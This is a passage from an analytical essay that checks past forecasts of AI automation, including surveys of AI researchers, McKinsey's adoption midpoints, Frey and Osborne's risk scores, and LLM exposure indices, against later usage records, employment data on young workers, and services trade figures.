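The researchers' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The milestone required machines to prove theorems routinely and choose which ones to prove. The models fairly clearly met the first part, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results that month (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). Whether they met the second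 is more debatable because people had posed the famous problems, though the models sometimes found answers that people had not guessed. For example, many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. OpenAI's proof put it at 9/4 (Andreas Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). A system that can do this research can presumably also do the Putnam contest, which uses problems with known solutions.

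Physical tasks took longer to automate than forecast. The researchers had expected machines to handle laundry by around 2022, yet in 2023 Frey and Osborne still considered complex handling work relatively safe from machines. The researchers' date for truck driving was 2027, which has not passed, although truck driving often appears on lists of failed AI forecasts. Frey and Osborne's forecast for transport looks weaker, because they had put most transport workers in their first wave of automation. In 2023 they wrote that companies had deployed autonomous vehicles mainly in harbours, mines and warehouses, although robotaxi trials were under way in several cities.

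The researchers seem to have been good at short-range dates. Their long-range forecasts look far too cautious, partly because the only ones that can have resolved by 2026 are for tasks that machines achieved early. Their forecasts that a machine would write a bestseller by 2049 and replace surgeons by 2053 may turn out to be about right or too early.

Even so, an error of three decades on mathematics is large, and it fits a pattern in which the researchers seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Of the four jobs for which the survey gives dates by region, they expected their own to be automated last. The median estimate for an AI researcher's work ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to 124 among those from North America. For truck drivers, the estimates were 10 to 13 years.

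Forecasters changed their minds slowly in response to new evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares answers to the same 32 questions in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before and after ChatGPT's release. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of only one year earlier.

### McKinsey's moving midpoint

McKinsey's *A Future That Works* (2017) was one of the few forecasts of the period to estimate both what machines could do and when firms would adopt them. It projected that firms would have automated half of the work activities of the time by about 2055, give or take 20 years.

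To arrive at its date, McKinsey listed 18 abilities, such as understanding language, sensing emotion and fine movement, and judged what level of each an activity needed. It estimated when technology would reach those levels, then added time for companies to turn the technology into a product. It assumed firms would adopt the product only once it cost less than the workers, and that adoption would then follow an S-shaped curve like those of earlier technologies.

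As an invented example, suppose that answering a billing query needs language understanding, which arrives in 2027, and that a usable product takes three more years. The product might immediately be cheaper than an American agent, so American firms would start to switch in 2030. It might take another five years to become cheaper than a Filipino agent, so in 2035 firms would start to automate work already in Manila. If language understanding arrived in 2023 instead, both dates would be four years earlier. The dates for an activity that also needs a robot hand would not change, because the last ability to arrive sets them.

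*The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) moved McKinsey's estimate of the earliest year in which technology might understand language as well as a typical person from 2027 to 2023. The earlier forecast was clearly wrong, because the outcome fell outside the range that McKinsey had thought possible. The gap of about four years is close to the researchers' error on essays. McKinsey also raised its estimate of the share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate from about half to between 60 and 70 percent, and moved its midpoint for adoption to 2045, within a range of 2030 to 2060.

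Between 2017 and 2023, McKinsey moved its midpoint ten years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 38 years to 22. It also now expected the largest changes in educated, better-paid work, which it had earlier thought harder to automate. McKinsey deserves some credit for a method that let it identify exactly which input was wrong, which was much harder to do with Frey and Osborne's single probability for each occupation.

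It is too early to tell which midpoint is closer to the truth. The language date suggests that McKinsey was too cautious about capability, but nothing so far shows that it underestimated how quickly firms adopt the technology.

### Which occupations use LLMs

A forecaster who got the year wrong could still have ranked occupations correctly, and those rankings can now be compared with companies' records of how people use LLMs.

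Eloundou and colleagues provided the first ranking made specifically for LLMs. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 labelled each task in the O*NET database according to whether an LLM could halve the time it took. A task scored 1 if the LLM could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. These ratings from early 2023 were also forecasts, though the raters knew much more about the technology than anyone did in 2021.

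In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied how people used the Copilot chatbot. They had an LLM match each of 200,000 anonymous American conversations from January to September 2024 to O*NET work activities. An activity counted if it made up at least 0.05 percent of use, and it got more weight if Copilot usually completed the request and could do a good part of the work. An occupation's score depended on how many of its important activities counted.

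For their measure, Massenkoff and McCrory instead counted tasks that appeared often enough in work-related Claude use. They gave full weight to tasks that people handed over entirely and half weight to those where Claude only assisted, then averaged the results, weighting each task by the time it takes.

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compares seven exposure measures with each occupation's share of Claude use. It is especially helpful here because it includes a pre-2022 index, published by Felten and colleagues in 2021. The table gives two correlations for most pairs. The ordinary correlation measures how closely higher scores go with proportionally more use, and the rank correlation measures only how similar the order is.

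| Ranking | Compared with | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | Copilot score | 0.73 | Not given |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | Share of a job's tasks covered by Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023), human ratings | Share of all Claude use | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | Share of all Claude use | 0.22 | 0.56 |
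| Copilot score | Share of all Claude use | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The figures in the second row come from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which covers 756 occupations. They make Eloundou and colleagues' ratings look better than they should, because Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task as covered only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible, so the two measures agree partly by construction. The third and fourth rows allow a fairer comparison. An index finished before ChatGPT existed ranked occupations almost as well as one made after it, and slightly better than a score based on actual use of a rival chatbot.

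The ordinary correlations are low because programmers and software developers alone account for more than 13 percent of Claude use, and no index predicted so large a gap between them and everyone else. Adhikari found that no measure explained more than about 13 percent of the variation in how much occupations used Claude. The indexes ranked occupations by use roughly correctly but did not predict the amounts, which may be why Brookings reported little correlation between Claude use and exposure while other researchers reported a fairly strong one.

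Usage records are a flawed measure of what AI can do, because they also reflect who chose to open an account. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) finds that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those from businesses, but 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. An occupation can have low usage because its workers have no access to the tool, or because they have already lost the work to it, a possibility that complicates studies of call centres.

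The skew persisted in the June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), where computing workers were about 30 percent of the Claude users who answered the survey. The survey asked roughly 9,700 people what share of their work AI could do on its own, and their answers rose with both the theoretical and the usage-based measures. This is a useful check on those measures, although the respondents use Claude regularly. People in high-income countries put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people elsewhere did. The indices by Felten, Eloundou, Tomlinson and their colleagues all start from American job descriptions, so they may understate the share of work AI can do in a place like Manila.

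### The occupations that changed places

Adhikari did not include Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their ranking has to be judged indirectly, and it does poorly. When Eloundou and colleagues predicted their LLM ratings from all the earlier measures at once, a higher Frey and Osborne probability went with slightly lower exposure to LLMs, with the other measures held constant. Two later indices built for the same purpose, in *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), are also negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's.

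Frey and Osborne's forecast differs from newer models largely in how it relates to pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.56 between their automation probabilities and wages, so the jobs they considered most at risk tended to pay less. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, found that models published since 2020 link exposure to higher salaries. Data on actual AI use also link exposure to higher pay, though sometimes only weakly. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure, while Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation with wages of only 0.13. Some of the difference probably arises because Massenkoff and McCrory used data from Claude, which has many programmers among its users.

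The forecasters who studied AI separately were right that it would reach well-paid graduates. They overstated how far it would pass over ordinary clerks and sales staff, as individual occupations show:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | An AI-specific ranking | Measured use of LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Webb: 1.96, far above average | Claude covers 75% of tasks, the most of any occupation |
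| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Webb: −0.34 for office support | Second-highest coverage by Claude |
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | Webb: −0.34 for office support | Claude covers 67% of tasks |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Felten and colleagues (2017 draft): second from last | High Copilot score for their group, little Claude use |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | Webb: −1.37, far below average | No coverage by Claude |

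Frey and Osborne were right about data entry and, if the Copilot score is the better guide, about telemarketers. They were wrong about programmers and, at least so far, about cooks. The software engineers, journalists and scientists they rated as low risk now use LLMs heavily.

Webb was right about cooks and programmers but wrong about office work. Tomlinson and colleagues' scores for groups of occupations range from 0.03 to 0.38, and the group of clerks that includes customer service representatives scored 0.33, the third highest. Webb had given farming, fishing and forestry the highest exposure of any group, but agricultural workers scored only 0.06 on the same scale. The AI patents he used covered a lot of machinery, while the AI that spread fastest was software that reads and writes text.

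Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a mixed record at the top and bottom of their list. They ranked concierges joint first, and the group containing concierges had a high Copilot score of 0.30. They ranked massage therapists last, and the group containing them scored 0.06. But they put undertakers near the top, though their group scored 0.14, and archaeologists near the bottom, though social scientists scored 0.26.

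Measures of AI usage disagree about clerks. Adhikari found that payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries used Claude much less than their exposure predicted, and suggested that rigid company systems and compliance rules were holding them back. Massenkoff and McCrory ranked data entry keyers among the most exposed workers in America. Both can be right, since Adhikari measured an occupation's share of all AI use, while Massenkoff and McCrory measured the share of an occupation's tasks that AI performs. A small occupation whose main task is now done by software would score low on the first measure and high on the second. The second is more relevant to a back office in Manila.

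### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, ten years on

Frey and Osborne's first forecast depended on three bottlenecks to automation: social intelligence, creative intelligence, and perception and manipulation. In 2023 they reconsidered each one and asked whether they had underestimated automation.

They largely conceded that they had been wrong about social intelligence. In 2013, they had thought chatbots were so poor that work needing human-level conversation looked safe. They now thought AI could replace people in many virtual settings, and expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They still saw a role for people in work done in person and in long relationships where trust matters. Amazon, for example, gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to negotiate small contracts.

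They state the new rule broadly: "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". This seriously undermines Baldwin and Forslid's optimism about telemigrants, whose jobs consist only of remote tasks. In 2013, Blinder's list of offshorable jobs partly overlapped with Frey and Osborne's list of automatable ones. Under the new rule, almost all the jobs on Blinder's list would also belong on Frey and Osborne's.

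They conceded less on creativity. They thought generative AI recombined existing work, so it could write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. They argued that AI does best when people know what to optimise for, and that nobody knows this when the aim is something new.

Frey and Osborne assumed that success in original work can never be specified precisely, and the mathematics of 2026 counts against this. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the AI proof of it contained a completely new construction. Frey and Osborne's own criterion helps explain how this could happen. Because a computer can check a proof, a mathematician can say precisely what counts as success without knowing what the proof will look like. Nobody has a similar check for great films,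 so the bottleneck to automation may well remain there.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast held up best for perception and manipulation. In 2023 they still judged jobs centred on complex handling to be relatively safe, partly because a fatal accident cannot be undone. LLM use is consistent with this, since about 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have jobs with no coverage by Claude. That is weak evidence, though, because a chatbot cannot do physical work.

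This is a mixed result for their ranking. Many of the jobs they rated as high risk involve physical work that they thought was simple enough for machines. If robots still can't handle a restaurant kitchen, the bottleneck was wider than they assumed, and their labels were too pessimistic about low-paid workers. They also criticised forecasts that count automatable tasks, arguing that engineers usually redesign the work. Demand for lamplighters, for example, fell once substations controlled the streetlights, even though no robot ever learned to climb lampposts. This is a good objection, but their list of jobs already automated in this way oddly included truck drivers.

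Frey and Osborne's 2023 forecasts are becoming outdated too. They doubted that developers could enlarge training data much further, and thought LLMs might not get much better than the models of the day. Frey told Fortune that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", and the pair declined to publish a new headline number (Meyer 2023, *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*). They hedged by assuming no major breakthroughs, which makes the forecast hard to refute, because almost any advance can be called a breakthrough afterwards. Still, they underestimated AI's later progress, much as they had underestimated its social and creative abilities in 2013.

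### Which method ranked best

Of the rankings published before ChatGPT, the 2021 index by Felten and colleagues seems to have ordered occupations most accurately. Its rank correlation with Claude use is 0.56, close to that of measures designed with LLMs in mind. It rated both clerks and programmers as exposed, while Webb's ranking and Frey and Osborne's each missed one of the two.

The evidence is mixed. The index in *Towards the Terminator Economy* agrees more with Felten's index than with Webb's, while the one in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* is negatively related to Felten's and positively related to Webb's. But both indices are judgements about what AI could do, whereas Adhikari's comparison is with what people did.

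The 2021 version of Felten and colleagues' score may have succeeded because it no longer weighted each area of AI by its recent progress. Eloundou and colleagues included the 2018 version, which used that weighting, in their regression and found almost no relationship with exposure to LLMs. A rise of one standard deviation in the 2018 score was associated with an increase of less than 0.01 in LLM exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the same rise in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' suitability score.

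After dropping those weights, Felten and colleagues no longer had to guess which branch of AI would advance fastest. They only had to judge which human abilities the field as a whole was working on, and most of it was working on reading, listening, seeing and reasoning. Leaving out robots also helped, because robotics lagged behind the other branches.

That was partly luck, because the same index would have looked wrong if robotics had suddenly advanced. The index also ranked occupations but did not show how far apart they would be. An official reading it in 2021 would have learned that accountants, credit clerks and programmers were all more exposed than roofers, but not that programmers would take up AI so much faster than the clerks.

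## Whether the jobs marked as at risk disappeared

Employment statistics are a better test of the job forecasts than records of LLM use, because an occupation can use LLMs heavily and still employ more people each year. Rich countries count workers by occupation, and economists have compared those counts with the forecasters' risk scores several times since 2019. Comparisons that stop before 2020 cover robots, ordinary software and early machine learning, while those that run to 2024 or 2026 also cover LLMs. The later data also reflect the pandemic and the jump in interest rates, which makes the effect of LLMs harder to isolate.

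### Before large language models

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) first examined the 70 hand labels used to produce the 47 percent estimate. Frey and Osborne had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable. O*NET lists 17 tasks for that job, including interviewing staff, supervising audits and advising managers, and Coelli and Borland found it hard to see how a group of experts had agreed that machines could do all of them. Frey and Osborne had also told the experts to assume that enough data was available, although collecting information is a large part of many professionals' work.

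Coelli and Borland suspected that technologists overrate technology, much as surgeons can overrate their own treatments. That may have been true of the 2013 workshop, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated AI's progress in essay writing and mathematics.

Coelli and Borland's most damaging finding was that Frey and Osborne's model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that demanded more dexterity or more work in cramped spaces. Frey and Osborne had named handling objects in awkward places as a barrier to automation. That barrier has lasted best, but it hardly affected the 47 percent estimate, which helps explain why roofers scored 0.90 and dishwashers 0.77. Coelli and Borland also thought the two waves of automation that Frey and Osborne described were probably an artefact of the method. The classifier pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the hand labels split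 almost evenly, so a gap in the middle would appear whatever machines could do.

They then compared the probabilities with employment in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Employment grew about 6.6 percentage points less in occupations with a probability near 1 than in those with a probability near 0. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Employment in the high-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7.4 percent.

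Economists already had a simpler way to sort jobs, by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental. When Coelli and Borland added those categories to the comparison, the difference linked to Frey and Osborne's scores shrank to 2.7 points, small enough to be chance. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1 percent, and every other category by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of the workers in those routine jobs at high risk, so their method had mostly reproduced an existing category. It also made some large errors of its own. They rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

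Five years is a short time to test a forecast that looks one or two decades ahead. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) examined whether automation had sped up over a longer period, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The average level had not clearly changed, and neither had the features that predicted it. The best predictor was whether equipment set the pace of the work, which is more typical of factory lines than of AI. Jobs that became more automated saw no particular change in pay or employment.

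In *Automation*, a post about the study on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that the experts' standards might have drifted. If they expected more of a "highly automated" job in 2019 than in 1999, automation could have risen a lot without showing up in their ratings. Scholl and Hanson nonetheless concluded that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution did come. Their data cannot support that conclusion, because they found no such revolution in it.

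The OECD ran the widest test, drawing on research by Georgieff and Milanez. It covered 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and used the OECD's own risk estimates, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. All the occupations that shrank had started with a high risk, and the steepest fall, 13.5 percent, was among a residual group of clerical workers. One exception was food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of all, with half their jobs above the high-risk threshold. Their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except computing professionals.

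Job stability followed the same pattern. For every 10 points of extra risk, the average time workers had spent with their employer fell by about a month over the seven years, after allowing for age.

In a 2022 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel looked up what had happened to 27 jobs that writers on automation often mention as examples. Earlier computing had probably not affected ten of them, including truck drivers, janitors and fast-food workers, so these are the cleanest test of the effects of robots and AI. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment overall. Employment in the other 17, including cashiers, paralegals and telemarketers, grew by only 2.7 percent, but older technology such as websites and office software had been affecting those jobs for years.

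Handel also checked a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said the outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, although their share of all physicians slipped slightly. These figures cover only the first three years of Hinton's forecast.

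### How total employment rose anyway

*Oops*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the bluntest argument against Frey and Osborne, which was that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013, so the predicted 47 percent job loss had not happened. Handel made a similar but more careful comparison. For 47 percent of all jobs to disappear in 20 years, employment would have to shrink by about a quarter each decade, and only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, had shrunk that fast between 1999 and 2018.

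Both comparisons test a forecast that Frey and Osborne did not make. But growth in total employment would not refute even a forecast that high-risk jobs would do worse than others, because both can happen at once. In Coelli and Borland's figures, high-risk jobs grew by 7.4 percent from 2013 to 2018 and the rest by 10.9 percent. If 47 of every 100 jobs were at high risk in 2013, there would be about 109 jobs in 2018, and the high-risk share would have fallen from 47 percent to about 46 percent. Had the high-risk jobs kept pace with the others, there would have been about 1.6 more of them.

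Automation could have reduced employment in the high-risk group, relative to other jobs, by at most about 1.6 jobs per 100 over those five years, unless something else was holding down employment in the safer jobs or raising it in the risky ones.

Higher productivity probably helped keep total employment growing, and Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) weigh this effect against the tasks that workers lose. In the OECD's data, countries with a higher average risk in 2012 had no slower employment growth afterwards, and their productivity tended to grow faster. Population growth also raised total employment, though Handel notes that people who write about automation usually leave this out. The recovery from the financial crisis also added jobs in the countries the OECD studied.

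The employment rate of low-educated workers held up relative to that of other groups, even though 74 percent of them worked in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. This was mainly because the supply of low-educated workers shrank along with the demand. Their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points in seven years.

Whether the 47 percent estimate was wrong depends on how it is read. As a forecast of jobs lost, it would have failed badly, and readers who took it that way were misled. As a ranking of jobs by risk, it pointed in the right direction, but only weakly, and an official in 2013 would have done about as well by worrying about routine office work. As an estimate of what machines could do, it cannot be tested against employment figures.

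### From 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested an old measure and a new one on the same jobs. They took the 80 occupations with the highest and lowest scores in Tomlinson and colleagues' study of Microsoft's Copilot, and found Frey and Osborne's probabilities for 70 of them. They looked up employment and wages from 2019 to 2024.

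Employment in occupations with high Copilot exposure scores rose by 4 percent to 8.62 million, while employment in low-scoring occupations, mostly manual work, fell by about 1 percent. Most of that gap opened in 2020, when the pandemic hit manual work harder. In 2024 the high-scoring group shrank slightly and the low-scoring group grew by 2.4 percent.

Employment grew by 8 percent on average in occupations that were low-risk by Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and fell by 6 percent in moderate-risk ones and 3 percent in high-risk ones. The order of the last two groups is unreliable because Broady and colleagues used simple averages, which give a tiny occupation as much weight as a huge one. Employment of fashion models, a high-risk job, rose by 131 percent, and without them the average fall in the high-risk group is about 6 percent. The sample also leaves out every occupation with a middling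 Copilot score.

Their tables show that the jobs both measures flagged did worst, which the overall averages hide. High-risk occupations where Copilot was also useful, such as telephone operators, proofreaders and brokerage clerks, shrank by about 11 percent on average, again excluding the models. High-risk occupations where it was little use, such as roofers and dishwashers, shrank by about 3 percent. This isn't evidence that LLMs caused the losses, because several of these occupations had been shrinking for decades.

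Earlier trends and official projections help to show which changes were new. The table sets the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures beside those of Broady and colleagues:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change, 2008–18 | Official projection, 2019–29 | Change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | −14% | −51% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +1% | +3% | +28% |
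| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% | +4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | −2% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | +20% | −9% |

Employment of translators and customer service representatives, whose jobs consist largely of reading, writing and talking, went from fast growth to decline. Telemarketing, which Frey and Osborne gave their highest risk score, had lost half its jobs before LLMs existed. The Bureau attributed most of that loss to "do not call" registries and caller ID, so Frey and Osborne were right about the decline but largely wrong about its cause.

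The official projections were no better at predicting what would happen to individual jobs, although the Bureau came close on the 27 occupations as a group, projecting growth of 7.8 percent for 2008 to 2018 against an actual 7.5 percent. Its projections to 2029 can't be fully judged yet, but translator employment would need a remarkable recovery to meet them. However, the figures for 2019 to 2024 leave out the self-employed, so a translator who left an agency to go freelance would appear as a lost job.

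### The young workers

The strongest evidence of a change since ChatGPT's release comes from the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records and extends to June 2026 a study that first appeared in August 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, also helped write the 2018 rubric for rating tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to LLMs, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and tracked each group's employment from November 2022. Across all ages, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. They see no sign of widespread job losses, and they cite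 Gimbel and colleagues (2025) and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) as reaching the same view.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if their employment had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no such gap.

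News reports have put this gap at 13, 16 and then 19 percent, which makes it appear to have grown faster than it did. The 13 and 16 percent figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, while the 19 percent figure is a simple comparison. By the simple comparison, the gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025, so it widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months.

The gap arose as firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records, people mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly asked it for help. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and unexposed jobs.

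The gap is large for the workers affected but small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, so a 21-point shortfall in those jobs comes to at most about 1.2 percent of all employment in the sample. A shortfall that small could easily go unnoticed in a national employment total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older rankings, the 2018 suitability scores and Felten and colleagues' 2021 index, both of which predate ChatGPT. Young workers' employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations by these measures too, by 10 to 13 percent across the five alternatives they tried. The two rankings had therefore identified the right occupations for this group. But they gave a 23-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old programmer the same score, so no one could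 have used them to predict that the effect would stop at about age 30.

### AI, interest rates or over-hiring

According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the 2025 version appeared. The main rival explanation is that pandemic over-hiring ended when borrowing became expensive. The timing fits that explanation, since American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

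The critics have some good evidence in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own data. Compared with the least exposed fifth of occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The fall began more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and about 13 of the 30 points only reversed the pandemic boom.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and school closures or a weak market for graduates could have hurt young people in those jobs even without AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth halved, from 18 to 9 points. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 to 6 points, which could be chance. They reply that AI may harm young workers through education, since LLMs are best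 at the written knowledge that universities teach. That is plausible, but it means the adjustment can't separate the two explanations.

The critics can also point to the American Community Survey, a large government survey, in which the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that included zero. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13.2 points. The team's own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions in how the survey weights its answers. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs, so some of the 19 percent may not apply to the rest of the country.

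The strongest evidence for AI as a cause is what happened after 2022. The exposed jobs had returned to their old position by November 2022, so a correction of pandemic over-hiring should have stopped there. Instead, they fell about 17 points below it. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate, from 17.9 to 17.8 points, although that adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods. Removing computing occupations made almost no difference, and removing technology firms made only a little.

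The pattern by type of use is even harder to explain with interest rates, because high rates give firms no obvious reason to cut junior hiring where people hand tasks to Claude but maintain it where people ask Claude for help. Education does not explain everything either, because the gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30.

Remote work is a third possible explanation, since managers may be reluctant to train beginners they never meet. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data from online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result with payroll data, and they suspect the difference in data sources is the reason.

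On balance, interest rates and over-hiring explain the fall up to late 2022 fairly well, but they explain the widening since then poorly. AI probably accounts for some of what remains, but the education results mean its share could be half the headline figure or less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Better data could help show whether AI reduced junior hiring. American surveys record occupation but include too few workers in their early twenties, while the government's payroll records cover nearly everyone but can be sorted only by age and industry. Adding occupation to those records would show whether the gap exists outside ADP's clients. Researchers could also compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, although early adopters differ from other firms, and a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects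 to adopt AI later. They could also study a country where people took up LLMs but borrowing costs barely rose. The next few years in the United States will provide more evidence, because cheaper borrowing should revive junior hiring if expensive borrowing stopped it.

### The World Economic Forum's counts

The Forum's 2016 report forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 major economies by 2020. Employment instead grew in all 21 countries in the OECD's sample between 2012 and 2019, by 8.4 percent on average, and the United States alone added about 1.8 million jobs between 2018 and 2019. The Forum and the OECD covered different groups of countries, but the gap between the forecast and the outcome is too wide for that to matter much.

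The pandemic struck in the final year of the Forum's forecast. A count of jobs in 2020 alone could show the net loss the Forum predicted, but the employers it surveyed had not foreseen the cause. The forecast did better in expecting office and administrative staff to lose the most jobs, since routine office and sales jobs were the slowest-growing category in the United States from 2013 to 2018.

The later reports forecast net gains of 58 million jobs by 2022 and 12 million by 2025. The world's workforce grows with its population, so employment could rise and make these forecasts look successful even if technology had not contributed. Scoring them properly would require a baseline, which the Forum did not provide.

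Nobody has been able to check the Forum's forecasts that 75 million and 85 million jobs would disappear, because employment totals show only the net effect of workers arriving and leaving, not why they did so. Guessing the cause from the totals can be misleading, as the case of telemarketers shows. Programmers are another example, as their number fell by 41 percent between 2008 and 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the decline projected after that to offshoring.

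Company announcements are not much more help. Broady and colleagues note that when the clothing retailer H&M announced 181 layoffs at a Chicago customer service call centre in February 2026, it did not mention AI. In May, Meta planned to cut a tenth of its staff while reorganising to use more AI. Software may have taken over some of the work at H&M, and Meta may have needed the money for data centres. Outsiders can't tell whether AI replaced the workers in either case, and executives have reasons to exaggerate its role to investors or understate it to staff.

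Most of the change in the payroll data came through reduced hiring, so even a perfect record of layoffs would miss it. If a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires eight, nobody has been dismissed and no job has officially ended. The two people it would have hired will appear in the statistics as employed elsewhere or looking for work, with nothing to connect them to the firm or its software.

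## Whether trade grew as forecast

Trade forecasts are in one way easier to check than job forecasts, because governments record what their residents sell abroad. In the best-known trade forecast, from 2018, WTO economists expected new technology to raise services from 21 percent of world exports in 2016 to about 25 percent in 2030. A steady rise would have brought the share to about 23.6 percent by 2025.

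eTrade for all's *Digital services exports are growing fast* reports a share of 27 percent for 2025, a figure from UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development. UNCTAD's share and the WTO's measure different things, so this doesn't show that the forecast came true five years early. UNCTAD's share was already 23 percent in 2015, two points above the WTO's 21 percent for 2016. Even that 2016 figure was simulated, because Bekkers and colleagues, who built the WTO's model, started from 2011 data and calculated the later years.

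The published share of services in trade also depends on how statisticians count goods. Services exports were $9.56 trillion in 2025, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). That is 26.7 percent of trade if goods are counted from customs records, and 27.6 percent if they are counted from balance-of-payments records, which follow changes of ownership. The 0.9-point difference is about a third of the rise in the share that the forecast implied by 2025.

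Comparing the changes is fairer than comparing the levels. The published share rose by about 4 points in ten years, while the WTO's path implied a rise of just under 3 points over the same length of time. Without new technology, the model projected an almost flat share, at 21.1 percent in 2030. So the forecast was right about the direction of the change and, if anything, too low on its size.

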